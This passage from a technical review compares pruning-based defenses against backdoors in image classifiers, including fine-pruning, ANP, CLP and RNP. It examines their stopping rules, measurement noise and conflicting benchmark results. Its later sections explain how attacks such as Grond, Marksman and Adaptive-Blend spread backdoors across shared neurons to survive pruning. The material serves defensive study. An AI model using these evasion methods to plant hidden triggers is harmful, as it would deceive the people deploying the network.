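Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes a single target class. The limit on outliers that applies to CLP also applies here, so with ten classes, at most one can be more than two standard deviations below the average. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor with two target labels could therefore escape detection, or the defender could find only one of the labels.

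For the real target class, the vector closely matched the TAC of the neurons in the latent representation. Iwahana and colleagues argue that TAC must be small there because a hidden trigger changes the image only slightly. This doesn't follow, since a small change to an image can cause a large change inside the network, which is the premise of CLP. The measured match supports the method better than the argument does.

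They use the vector to fine-tune the network instead of pruning it, because fine-tuning worked better in their tests. The fine-tuning loss combines the ordinary loss on clean images with the loss on the same images, still correctly labeled, after adding the target class's vector to their representations. This trains the network to give the right answer even when its representation shifts as it would with the trigger.

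Iwahana and colleagues compared this method with RNP and TSBD, using defense data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives average clean accuracy, then average ASR, over six attacks:

| Test | No defense | RNP | TSBD | Reconstructed TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7% / 99.7% | 93.6% / 62.7% | 79.8% / 47.4% | 92.2% / 2.4% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.2% / 99.0% | 87.6% / 14.5% | 93.2% / 75.0% | 93.9% / 2.4% |
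| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 92.2% / 99.5% | 57.6% / 41.0% | 81.3% / 27.5% | 89.4% / 1.7% |

RNP and TSBD did far worse in this comparison than in the original tests. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RNP lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, which suggests that it pruned too few neurons. The larger defense set may also have hurt its performance, since Lin and colleagues had found that RNP failed with 5% of the training data and gave it 0.5% instead. TSBD's worst result was on BadNets, where accuracy fell to 29% and the ASR was still 91%. The comparison did not include the noise-based method.

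The new method was not the best on every attack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it left an ASR of 10.9% against BadNets, compared with 6.9% for RNP. The sharpness-aware fine-tuning of Zhu and colleagues, which doesn't try to identify backdoor neurons, did slightly better on average, with 92.9% accuracy and an ASR of 2.0%. But it left an average ASR of 34% on GTSRB. With ResNet-50 it left an ASR of 6.5%, although it kept slightly more accuracy than the method based on TAC.

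## How many neurons to prune and what it costs in clean accuracy

Every method so far gives each neuron a score or a mask, but the defender still has to decide when to stop pruning without being able to test whether the backdoor works.

### Four stopping rules

| Rule | What it needs | When it prunes too few | When it prunes too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy budget: prune until accuracy has fallen by a set amount | Labeled clean images | The backdoor shares neurons with the normal task, so the budget runs out first | The network has few backdoor neurons or none, and the rule spends the budget anyway |
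| Fixed fraction: prune the same share of every network | A ranking | The backdoor uses more neurons than the fraction covers | The backdoor uses fewer |
| Mask threshold: prune every mask below a set value | Labeled clean images, to learn the masks | Backdoor neurons end up with masks above the threshold | Useful neurons end up with masks below it |
| Outlier cut: prune scores far from the layer's mean | Scores only | Backdoor neurons have ordinary scores, or there are enough of them to move the cut | Useful neurons have unusual scores |

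Only the accuracy budget depends on the measured loss of clean accuracy, so it protects the normal task better than it removes the backdoor. Riaño and colleagues used a 4-point limit, and the attack success rate (ASR) did not change in three of their tests. The two largest drops, 25 and 28 percentage points, had standard errors of 14 and 27 points, so they may be due to chance.

The right fraction of neurons to prune varies a lot, although using a fixed fraction is simpler. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) tests its attack against a version of fine-pruning that removes the least active 20% of channels in each of several selected later convolutional layers. In 2018, Liu and colleagues had to remove more than two-thirds of a layer to disable each of their three backdoors, so removing 20% would have left all three working. With adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), Wu and Wang pruned 28% of the neurons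 in a fully connected digit classifier but only 1.4% in a convolutional one, and the attack success rate fell below 2% in both.

The number of neurons to prune depends on the attack, even within one network design. Li and colleagues, who introduced reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), ran ANP on ResNet-18, and it pruned 42 neurons for Blended and 199 for feature collision. They also used RNP's masks on a BadNets network to compare pruning by a threshold with pruning a fixed fraction of neurons. Pruning 1% removed 48 neurons and left 91.8% accuracy and an ASR of 0.5%, slightly worse than pruning 41 neurons with a threshold of 0.7. They prefer the threshold, but the difference is small and comes from one network.

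Pruning by a mask threshold adapts to the number of suspicious neurons, but the effect of a given threshold depends on the settings that produced the masks. Wu and Wang used a threshold of 0.2 with a perturbation budget of 0.4, while *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* uses a threshold of 0.5 with a budget of 0.012. A defender with a new kind of network can't simply copy either pair.

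An outlier cut needs no images, so a defender who uses one may have no way to notice even severe damage. In the 2025 test of Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), the WaNet network gave almost every image the same label after pruning. Twenty unlabeled photographs would have been enough to reveal this, but not to reveal the BadNets backdoor that still worked a third of the time in the same test.

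### What 500 images can measure

Suppose a network's true accuracy is $p$ and the defender measures it on $n$ randomly chosen images. The standard error of the measurement, its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a network's true clean accuracy is 93% and the defender measures it on 500 images, the standard error is 1.1 points. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the defender could easily measure anything from 91% to 95%.

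Measuring a loss of accuracy is a little easier, because the defender can use the same images before and after pruning. Most images get the same result both times and add no noise. Let $b$ be the share of images that the network classified correctly only before pruning, and $c$ the share that it classified correctly only afterwards. The loss is $b - c$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

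If pruning breaks 4% of the predictions and fixes 2%, the true loss is 2 points. How well the defender can measure it depends on the number of images:

| Images | A 2-point loss, in images | Standard error of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1.1 points |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.3 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.2 points |

With 500 images, the defender would measure a loss of 1 point or less about one time in five, and a loss of 3 points or more about as often. A 1-point limit on the loss amounts to five images, which is within the noise. Researchers can report losses this small because the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, but a defender with 500 can't reliably detect them.

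Error in measuring the accuracy loss matters most when the pruning that disables the backdoor brings the true loss close to the defender's limit. In Li and colleagues' BadNets network, the backdoor still worked after they pruned 23 neurons but not after they pruned 41. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points with 23 neurons pruned, 1.2 with 41 and 2.2 with 75. If these are the only choices, a defender with a 1-point limit would stop at 23 neurons even with perfect measurement, and one with a 2-point limit should stop at 41. But suppose that pruning 41 neurons makes 2.2% of the predictions newly wrong and 1% newly right. The loss measured on 500 images would then exceed 2 points about one time in eight, and the defender with the 2-point limit would go back to 23 neurons, leaving the backdoor in place.

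This calculation also assumes that the defender checks accuracy on images not used for pruning. ANP and RNP learn their masks from the defense data, so accuracy on those images is likely to overstate accuracy on new ones. Setting aside 100 of the 500 images for checking avoids that bias but more than doubles the standard error. Extra unlabeled images can help, because accuracy can't fall by more than the share of images whose predicted label changes after pruning.

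### Fine-pruning in three papers

Wu and Wang (2021), Zheng and colleagues (2022, the CLP paper) and Li and colleagues (2023) all tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. The average ASR afterwards was 21%, 39% and 56%, respectively. The papers used different attacks, so these averages are not directly comparable, but several attacks appear in more than one paper. Each cell gives the percentage points of accuracy lost, then the ASR after fine-pruning.

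| Attack | 2021 test | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 1.6 / 5.3% | 1.7 / 3.0% | 5.3 / 15.1% |
| Blended | 2.4 / 65.4% | 3.3 / 3.2% | 7.9 / 68.2% |
| Input-aware, one target | 2.3 / 20.7% | 6.8 / 21.3% | 8.1 / 41.7% |
| Clean-label | 1.9 / 3.4% | 2.1 / 93.2% | 6.1 / 24.4% |
| SIG | 2.0 / 0.3% | not tested | 6.7 / 19.2% |
| Trojan | not tested | 3.3 / 86.4% | 7.7 / 56.5% |
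| WaNet | not tested | 2.4 / 1.0% | 7.3 / 68.9% |
| Average of the first four | 2.0 / 23.7% | 3.5 / 30.2% | 6.8 / 37.4% |
| Average of all attacks in the paper | 2.0 / 21.3% | 3.2 / 39.3% | 7.8 / 56.5% |

The averages are closer on the four attacks that all three papers tested, so much of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. Results for individual attacks still differ widely. Fine-pruning removed the WaNet backdoor in the 2022 paper, but in the 2023 paper the backdoor still worked on 69% of triggered images. Fine-pruning nearly removed the Blended backdoor in the 2022 paper and mostly failed to remove it in the other two.

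The 93.2% for the clean-label attack is uncertain. Zheng and colleagues write that fine-pruning was the best of the defenses against this attack, but their table shows it as the worst. The table is probably right, since fine-pruning also did badly against the clean-label attack when Zhu and colleagues tested it on PreAct-ResNet18.

Several things differed between the tests:

- **How far they pruned.** Li and colleagues pruned until accuracy fell below 80%, which allowed a loss of 11 to 15 points before any recovery. Wu and Wang describe stopping at an obvious drop in accuracy, and Zheng and colleagues tuned the pruning ratio. This probably explains why accuracy fell most in 2023.
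- **How long they retrained.** Wu and Wang ran 2,000 updates. Zheng and colleagues trained for 20 epochs in batches of 128, which is about 80 updates on 500 images. Fine-pruning took 1,427 seconds in the first test and 15 in the second, too big a gap to blame on hardware alone.
- **How strong the attacks were.** The dirty-label attacks poisoned 5% of the images outside the target class in 2021 and 10% of the training set in the later papers. Higher poisoning rates usually make a backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning, so this difference should have favored the later tests.

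Both tests pruned only the last convolutional layer, so the choice of layer does not explain the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results. Chance explains only part of it. Over five runs, Wu and Wang's attack success rate for Blended had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the 3.2% that Zheng and colleagues report is more than four standard deviations below Wu and Wang's average.

The amount of clean data had a much larger effect. Increasing it from 500 to 5,000 images lowered Blended's ASR after Wu and Wang's fine-pruning from 65% to 0.4%, and the average ASR over six attacks from 21% to 2%. But the average loss of accuracy rose from 2.0 to 7.2 points. Wu and Wang suggest that a network can easily fit a few hundred images while changing little else, so it keeps both its accuracy and its backdoor.

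Rival defenses are also hard to test fairly. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues say they adjusted the other defenses for best performance. Yet pruning to 80% accuracy is a strange choice for fine-pruning, because it lost the most accuracy of the three tests and still left the highest average attack success rate. If researchers tuned a rival defense using its attack success rate, they also gave it help that a real defender wouldn't have.

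### Adversarial neuron pruning in three papers

The same three papers also tested ANP, which was a competing method only in the later two. Each cell again gives the percentage points of accuracy lost, followed by the ASR.

| Attack | 2021 test | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target | 3.5 / 0.5% | 2.2 / 5.4% | 1.8 / 0.5% |
| BadNets, all-to-all | not tested | 4.3 / 86.2% | 4.1 / 6.2% |
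| Blended | 1.4 / 0.5% | 0.5 / 5.0% | 0.8 / 0.5% |
| Input-aware, one target | 1.3 / 0.9% | 0.4 / 10.6% | 1.7 / 9.2% |
| Clean-label | 1.1 / 4.0% | 2.0 / 11.8% | 2.0 / 15.2% |
| Trojan | not tested | 0.6 / 8.1% | 0.8 / 1.0% |
| WaNet | not tested | 0.4 / 0.5% | 1.0 / 13.1% |
| Average of the paper's main results | 1.5 / 1.2% | 1.5 / 18.2% | 2.9 / 14.3% |

These results agree much better than those for fine-pruning. ANP worked best in the paper that introduced it, but in later tests the ASR after ANP was still 15% or less on most attacks. One attack in each later paper accounts for much of the higher average. The 2022 average falls from 18.2% to 6.9% without all-to-all BadNets, and the 2023 average falls from 14.3% to 8.7% without feature collision, which still had an ASR of 75% after ANP.

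The 2022 and 2023 results for ANP seriously contradict each other only on all-to-all BadNets, where the ASR is 86% in 2022 and 6% in 2023. Li and colleagues say they used the published ANP code for this test and selected its best results. If they selected by ASR, a defender could not have done the same. The likely copying mistake in the 2022 table probably doesn't affect the ANP results much, since Zheng and colleagues' other 2022 paper gives similar figures for the three affected attacks.

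Accuracy is less stable at lower poisoning rates. With about 5% BadNets poisoning and the same ANP settings, accuracy after pruning was 90.2% in Wu and Wang's test and 78.8% in one of Li and colleagues' tests, with an ASR below 2% in both. In Li and colleagues' test at 1% poisoning, ANP failed to preserve accuracy (59.4%) or remove the backdoor (75.8% ASR).

ANP also lost much more accuracy on other datasets. On ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it lowered average accuracy from 88.98% to 72.91%, a loss of 16 points. Two attacks were responsible:

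| Attack on ImageNet-12 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after ANP | ASR after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 88.5% | 85.2% | 10.3% |
| Trojan | 89.8% | 87.4% | 7.5% |
| Blended | 89.4% | 86.4% | 6.2% |
| SIG | 88.2% | 52.5% | 25.5% |
| Feature collision | 89.0% | 53.0% | 42.7% |

Against the other three attacks, accuracy fell by about 3 points on average. ANP also failed against SIG on German traffic signs, where it reduced the ASR to zero but lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 22.9%. A defender with 500 labeled images would notice such a large drop and could try again with a gentler setting. Li and colleagues report using the budget of 0.4 that Wu and Wang suggest for ResNet-18. Wu and Wang had to halve it for MobileNet-V2, so some of these large drops may be due to the setting rather than the method. The setting may also explain why ANP left EfficientNet-B0 with between 21% and 34% accuracy.

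### BackdoorBench and recent comparisons

Researchers were testing new methods in different settings and against few other methods. Wu and colleagues say this led to unfair comparisons and sometimes false conclusions, so they built BackdoorBench. It provides shared code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, and results for 11,492 attack-defense pairings across four network designs, four datasets and five poisoning rates. These results cover less than a quarter of all possible combinations, so a defender's own situation may not be among them. BackdoorBench also leaves out methods that Wu and colleagues found too complicated or too random to reproduce.

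Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-Guard*, compared their own defense with older ones at BackdoorBench's default settings. They used PreAct-ResNet18 and 10% of the clean training data, or 5,000 images, so their results are not directly comparable with the three earlier papers. Over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 23% and raised average accuracy slightly, from 92.5% to 92.8%. ANP did far worse:

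| Attack (*CL-Guard*, CIFAR-10) | No defense | Fine-pruning | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.7% / 93.5% | 91.8% / 1.0% | 58.4% / 86.2% |
| Blended | 93.4% / 98.2% | 92.9% / 5.6% | 90.3% / 95.8% |
| Trojan | 93.4% / 100% | 92.8% / 87.9% | 93.4% / 100% |
| SIG | 93.6% / 95.6% | 93.3% / 42.2% | 84.4% / 72.5% |
| Clean-label | 93.5% / 92.9% | 92.6% / 63.8% | 88.3% / 19.0% |
| Input-aware | 91.6% / 98.9% | 93.7% / 12.6% | 89.9% / 98.2% |
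| WaNet | 90.5% / 97.7% | 93.5% / 1.0% | 87.1% / 69.0% |

Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR). The published averages for ANP are 86.1% accuracy and 81.5% ASR, but the individual results average 85.6% accuracy and 82.0% ASR. In one of their tests against BadNets, on ResNet-18, Wu and Wang ran ANP with 5,000 clean images. The resulting model had 93.0% accuracy and 3.3% ASR.

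In the Trojan network, ANP changed neither accuracy nor ASR, so it apparently pruned no important neurons. In the BadNets network, it ruined the classifier, which may explain part of the high ASR. The same setting pruned too little in the Trojan network and too much in the BadNets network, which is a risk of using a fixed threshold when the masks are on different scales.

According to Xu and colleagues, BackdoorBench selects ANP's threshold using the ASR on the test set. If Xiao and colleagues used the same rule, they chose the threshold with information that no real defender would have, and the ASR was still at least 69% for ten of the eleven attacks. Their results don't show whether the high ASR comes from the network design, the default settings or the code.

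The fine-pruning results are more consistent with earlier work. Zhu and colleagues used the same network design with half as much clean data, and their ASRs for Blended, the input-aware attack and WaNet were all within 3 points of those in *CL-Guard*. Fine-pruning also failed against the Trojan and clean-label attacks in both tests. The results for SIG differ, with 7% in the older test and 42% in the newer one. A defender using this network design can be somewhat more confident about which attacks fine-pruning removes, but still won't know which attack they face.

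Averages can hide this split between success and failure. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports an average ASR of 32.6% after fine-pruning and 32.2% after ANP, but the medians are 12.8% and 9.3%. Both methods left a fairly low ASR in most tests and a very high one in a few. The comparison covers only cases where the paper's own defense correctly identified the target label, so it leaves out that defense's worst failures. Fine-pruning shows the same pattern in *CL-Guard*, with a median ASR of 11% and an average of 23%.

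On Tiny ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues found an average attack success rate of 38% after fine-pruning and 67% after ANP. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues had reported the opposite order on the same dataset, with 47% after fine-pruning and 18% after ANP.

### Separating the cost of pruning from poor training

In *CL-Guard*, fine-pruning raised average clean accuracy, which is surprising because repairing a backdoored network usually lowers it. The gain came from three of the eleven attacks. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points for WaNet, 2.7 for BPPA (which reduces the number of colors in the image) and 2.2 for the input-aware attack. It fell by an average of 0.6 points for the other eight.

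Xu and colleagues traced gains like these to how BackdoorBench trains the backdoored networks. Training normally ends with a low learning rate, which lets the network settle on a good solution. For these three attacks, BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs but schedules the first reduction for epoch 100, so the learning rate never falls and the networks end up less accurate than they could be. Fine-tuning then finishes their training, and the resulting gain in accuracy hides any loss the defense causes.

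To isolate the accuracy lost to the defense itself, Xu and colleagues apply each defense to a twin of the backdoored network. The twin has the same design, training schedule and random seed, but its training data contains at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. They call the accuracy that the twin loses the tare, after the container weight that a scale subtracts.

They then swapped the training schedules of WaNet and BadNets and measured the average tare of fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation:

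| Twin of | Learning rate never falls | Learning rate falls normally |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet network | −1.8 points | +0.8 points |
| BadNets network | −2.1 points | +0.5 points |

A negative tare means the twin became more accurate. For both attacks, the schedule determined whether the tare was positive or negative, so the published gains are little help in judging whether WaNet can be removed more easily, or with less loss of clean accuracy, than BadNets.

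This affects the two-stage backdoor defense (TSBD) of Lin and colleagues, which slightly raised the average accuracy of the networks it repaired. When Xu and colleagues reran TSBD with the published code, a matching network with no backdoor also became more accurate, and its gain was 38% as large as that of the backdoored networks. TSBD's average gain becomes a loss if two of the affected results are left out or compared with a better starting point.

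With normally trained BadNets networks, seven of the eight defenses that Xu and colleagues tested lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.1 to 5.7 points, and the eighth usually destroyed it. These losses matter to any defender who prunes a suspicious network as a precaution, because the network may not have a backdoor.

How much fine-pruning lowers clean accuracy also depends on the amount of clean data. In networks with no backdoor, Xu and colleagues found a drop of 3.8 points with 1% of the training data and 0.3 points with all of it. Wu and Wang had earlier found that the drop grew between 1% and 10%, so more data doesn't guarantee a smaller drop in every implementation. A reported drop is of little use to a defender unless the paper also gives the amount of data.

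### Losses confined to one class

The main tables in all these comparisons give only average clean accuracy, which can hide damage to a single class. On CIFAR-10, an average loss of 2 points could be a 20-point loss in one class. In *CL-Guard*, the BadNets network had 58% accuracy after pruning with ANP, which could even mean that its accuracy on several classes was close to zero.

Pruning may reduce accuracy on the target class more than on other classes, because the neurons that push triggered images toward the target label may also help the network recognize genuine members of that class. These tables can't show whether this happens, but researchers could check without further experiments by publishing accuracy for each class before and after pruning.

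A defender can make the same check, but with few images per class it reveals only large losses. A set of 500 CIFAR-10 images has about 50 per class, so a 20-point loss in one class would affect about ten images and be easy to see. A 5-point loss would affect two or three, too few to distinguish from chance. The same number of German traffic sign images, spread over 43 classes, gives about 12 per class, and 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes give only five.

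## Attacks that spread the backdoor over neurons clean inputs need

Each score that defenders use works only if backdoor neurons are unusual in some way, such as being inactive on clean images, having large weights, or reacting strongly to small weight changes. If an attacker makes the backdoor's neurons ordinary by all of these measures, the defender can weaken the backdoor only by removing neurons that the normal task needs. Liu and colleagues' pruning-aware attack did this in 2018 for inactivity alone. Some later attacks survive pruning based on several of these scores.

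### Why a thinly spread backdoor is hard to prune

Suppose a trigger adds 10 to the target label's score and needs to add at least 6 to beat the correct label. If five neurons contribute 2 each, the backdoor fails once the defender has pruned three of them. If 500 neurons contribute 0.02 each, the defender has to prune 201. At its usual threshold, Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP) always prunes less than 10% of a layer, so it could not prune that many in a layer of 512 channels. Other methods could, but if clean inputs also use those neurons, pruning them lowers clean accuracy along with the attack success rate (ASR).

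The DFBA attack, at the opposite extreme, writes its backdoor into a single neuron in each layer before the output. In tests from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, fine-pruning reduced its attack success rate from 100% to 0.03%, and accuracy fell by only two points.

Triggered images can look like clean ones inside the network and still depend on different neurons. The SSDT attack poisons only certain source classes, which blurs the difference between clean and triggered representations. Four pruning methods still reduced its ASR from 90% to between 0.6% and 3.3%, with little change in accuracy. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* explains such results with trigger-activated change (TAC). Networks backdoored by existing attacks, including attacks built to hide in images or in representations, had neurons with much higher TAC than any in a clean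 network.

### Features made to collide with clean ones

In a feature-collision attack, the attacker optimizes images so that the network's internal features for them match those of clean images from another class. Li and colleagues, who introduced reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), tested a version that makes the network classify images from one source class as one target class. They also tested LIRA and Adaptive-Blend, whose triggers blend in with clean data. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the defender has 500 clean images.

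| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 94.67% / 100% | 87.62% / 98.45% | 81.97% / 74.75% | 90.93% / 1.80% |
| LIRA | 92.71% / 100% | 83.12% / 87.78% | 87.78% / 20.25% | 92.26% / 13.51% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 92.16% / 71.86% | 81.82% / 85.22% | 90.16% / 23.71% | 90.38% / 1.09% |

Against feature collision, ANP removed 199 neurons and RNP removed 155. ANP also reduced accuracy more and still left most of the backdoor, so many of the neurons it removed were probably the wrong ones. Li and colleagues suspect that small weight changes can't locate backdoor neurons once the attacker has matched the backdoor's features to clean ones.

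RNP's result shows that the overlap between backdoor neurons and the neurons clean inputs need was far from complete. RNP removed 155 neurons, about 3% of the network, and accuracy fell by 3.7 points. The overlap was enough to hide the backdoor from ANP's score, even though the network could still function without most of the neurons involved.

RNP needed both its unlearning and recovery steps to find those neurons. When Li and colleagues skipped recovery and pruned right after unlearning, the ASR fell to 7.5%, but accuracy fell to 18.2%. RNP was also less effective on larger images. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, feature collision still succeeded 17% of the time after RNP, and accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.4%.

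### Triggers trained to blend in

LIRA trains a second network together with the classifier to draw an almost invisible trigger for each image, so the trigger can adapt to features the classifier already uses. LIRA's backdoor involved more neurons than the simple patch used by BadNets. RNP removed 112 neurons for LIRA and 41 for BadNets, while ANP removed 158 for LIRA and 94 for BadNets.

Adaptive-Blend hides its backdoor by manipulating the training data. Some images that carry the trigger keep their correct labels, so the trigger is a less reliable sign of the target class. The attacker also varies the trigger during training and uses a stronger one after training.

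Fine-pruning raised the ASR of Adaptive-Blend from 71.86% to 85.22%, and that of SIG on the ImageNet subset from 74% to 88%. This is probably because pruning damaged the evidence for the correct label more than the evidence for the target. For example, a triggered image that scores 5 for its correct label and 4 for the target is classified correctly. If pruning lowers these scores to 3 and 3.5, the attack succeeds, even though the backdoor is weaker.

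Adaptive-Blend was harder to remove in the 2025 tests. Its ASR was 99.7% with no defense, 95.5% after fine-pruning, 67.7% after ANP and 99.6% after CLP. RNP lowered the ASR to 1.6%, but accuracy fell from 92.7% to 78.6%, a loss of 14 points compared with less than two in 2023. The lower poisoning rate, 5% instead of 10%, may explain part of the difference, since RNP loses more accuracy when the attacker poisons fewer images.

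Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, extended the trained trigger so that the attacker can choose any target label each time they use it. The trigger function is

$$T(c, x) = x + g(c, x), \qquad \|g(c,x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the image, $c$ is the label the attacker wants, $g$ is the network that draws the trigger, and $\epsilon$ limits how far any pixel can change. Doan and colleagues pruned dormant neurons from networks trained on four image datasets. At every level of pruning, clean accuracy fell considerably more than the ASR did. This suggests that the backdoor relies on active neurons, although the experiment says nothing about scores other than inactivity.

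Marksman also evaded Neural Cleanse, which looks for a label that the network assigns after an unusually small change to the image and flagged none of the Marksman networks. Marksman gives every label its own trigger, so no label needs to stand out from the rest.

### Clean-label poisoning

Riaño and colleagues published a clean-label attack on spiking networks in July 2026. These networks can process data from event cameras, which record the place, time and direction of each change in brightness. The attacker changes only the event times, and only in recordings that already belong to the target class. One trigger compresses a whole recording into a short burst, and another moves events toward the start. The labels stay correct, and each pixel keeps the same number of events.

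At least one of the triggers reached an ASR of 100% in five of the six combinations of dataset and network. On N-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the burst trigger needed only 59 altered recordings out of 60,000. A clean network almost never gave the altered recordings the target label, so the backdoored network had learned the response from the poisoned data.

Riaño and colleagues then pruned the last layer of spiking neurons before the output, starting with those that fired least on 2,000 clean recordings. They stopped once accuracy had fallen by 4 points. The table gives the change in percentage points, with the standard error over three runs.

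| Dataset | Network | Accuracy lost | Fall in ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Convolutional | 4 | 0 ± 0 |
| N-MNIST | Transformer | 4 | 0 ± 0 |
| DVS-Gesture | Convolutional | 5 | 25 ± 14 |
| DVS-Gesture | Transformer | 5 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Convolutional | 4 | 12 ± 11 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Transformer | 4 | 28 ± 27 |

Pruning within the allowed loss of accuracy barely weakened the backdoor, and even the three falls in attack success may be due to chance. Riaño and colleagues did not retrain the pruned networks, so fine-pruning, which includes retraining, might do better.

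They argue that a clean-label attacker never edits the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons it already uses for clean inputs. This reasoning is incomplete, because an attacker who poisons data with wrong labels doesn't edit the weights either, and such attacks can produce separate backdoor neurons. A better reason may be that the trigger appears in training only alongside genuine features of the target class, so the neurons that detect those features can learn to respond to the trigger too.

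Riaño and colleagues did not measure how many neurons the two tasks share, but another of their experiments offers some evidence. Spectral Signatures, a method for finding poisoned training examples, looks for unusual patterns in the average firing rates of the same layer. In the convolutional N-MNIST network, it found every recording with the burst trigger and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones. The trigger therefore clearly changed the layer's firing rates, yet pruning the least active neurons did not reduce the ASR, as one would expect if the trigger acts through neurons that are active on clean recordings.

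The choice of trigger seems to matter more than correct labels in protecting a backdoor from pruning. In the 2025 tests on ordinary images, CLP lowered the ASR of Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack from 100% to 0.4%. Narcissus, a clean-label attack whose trigger the attacker optimizes on a separate network, still had an ASR of 97.8% after CLP and 94.6% after RNP.

### Training aimed at the defender's score

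Li and colleagues designed two attacks against their own method, RNP. In the first, they trained a backdoored network to match the activations of a clean one, so that its neurons would behave normally. In the second, they used RNP to find the backdoor neurons, perturbed those neurons, and fine-tuned the network on clean images.

The first attack had an ASR of 24.8% after ANP and 13.2% after RNP. The second had an ASR of 73.4% before any defense, 54.0% after ANP and 18.1% after RNP. RNP worked fairly well against both attacks, but Li and colleagues invented it, so they had less reason than a real attacker to keep searching for a way around it. They say that more advanced attacks could break RNP.

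*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* introduced the Grond attack in 2025, in which the attacker controls training. After each pass through the training data, the attacker scores every channel much as the CLP defense does and replaces the outliers' weights with the layer's average weights. The network must then relearn the backdoor without those channels, and over many rounds the backdoor spreads across the network.

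Grond's trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker optimizes on a separate clean network to push images toward the target class. The attacker adds it only to training images of that class, so the labels stay correct. The table gives clean accuracy, then ASR, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The percentages after Grond's name are poisoning rates, and the other two attacks use a rate of 5%.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
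|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1% / 100% | 92.4% / 71.7% | 91.6% / 1.1% | 89.0% / 49.0% | 84.0% / 13.8% |
| Narcissus | 93.6% / 99.6% | 93.5% / 96.5% | 89.8% / 49.2% | 93.2% / 97.8% | 91.1% / 94.6% |
| Grond, 5% | 93.4% / 98.0% | 93.1% / 99.7% | 91.4% / 94.0% | 93.3% / 87.9% | 91.8% / 85.2% |
| Grond, 1% | 94.3% / 93.5% | 93.3% / 96.3% | 92.9% / 91.5% | 94.3% / 87.6% | 92.1% / 94.9% |
| Grond, 0.5% | 94.4% / 92.9% | 93.3% / 91.0% | 93.9% / 84.0% | 94.5% / 86.8% | 92.0% / 84.6% |

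No pruning method brought Grond's ASR below 84%. Accuracy fell by less than 2.5 points in every case, so the defender would have noticed nothing wrong. The methods removed neurons that mattered little to either clean accuracy or the backdoor.

Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor, although Liu and colleagues had expected it to work on backdoors in active neurons. Plain fine-tuning left an attack success rate (ASR) of 94% at a 5% poisoning rate and 83% at 0.5%. Zhu and colleagues' sharpness-aware version reduced the ASR of each of the 12 older attacks to 24% or less, but left Grond's at 77% to 80%.

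It is unclear how much of Grond's resistance comes from training against CLP's score. Narcissus doesn't train against that score, yet it survived CLP better than Grond did. Grond's clearest advantage was against ANP, where its ASR at 5% poisoning was almost twice that of Narcissus. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* reports that adding the training step to other attacks made most of them much harder to remove, which is better evidence that the step helps.

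Grond's trigger is optimized to push images toward one class, and such a pattern can fool some networks that have no backdoor. Removing the backdoor completely therefore might not bring the attack success rate to zero. A fair test of the repair would compare the pruned network with a clean one on the same triggered images.

An attacker with this much control has other options as well, such as rewriting the stored batch-normalization statistics that some scores rely on.

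### What sharing neurons costs the attacker

If sharing neurons made the backdoor less reliable or the network less accurate, a user might reject the network before pruning it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the BadNets network had 93.4% accuracy and an ASR of 100% before any defense. The comparison with harder attacks is rough, because accuracy can vary a little between training runs:

| Attack | Accuracy compared with BadNets | ASR compared with BadNets |
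|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | +1.3 points | No difference |
| LIRA | −0.7 points | No difference |
| Adaptive-Blend | −1.2 points | −28 points |
| Second attack on RNP | −4.8 points | −27 points |

Feature collision was the hardest of these attacks for ANP to remove, and the attacker lost nothing on either measure. It was less flexible, though, because this version worked on only one source class. Adaptive-Blend's main drawback was lower reliability, but even that is uncertain, because its ASR was almost 100% in the 2025 tests.

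At a 5% poisoning rate, Grond's network was slightly more accurate than the BadNets one, and its attack success rate was only two percentage points lower.

Doan and colleagues compared networks backdoored by Marksman with networks that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, Marksman lowered accuracy by half a percentage point and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. A simpler attack that used a different patch for each target label had an ASR of only 49% at that poisoning rate. With 50% poisoning, its ASR reached 99%, but accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Marksman avoided this tradeoff by training the trigger and the classifier together.

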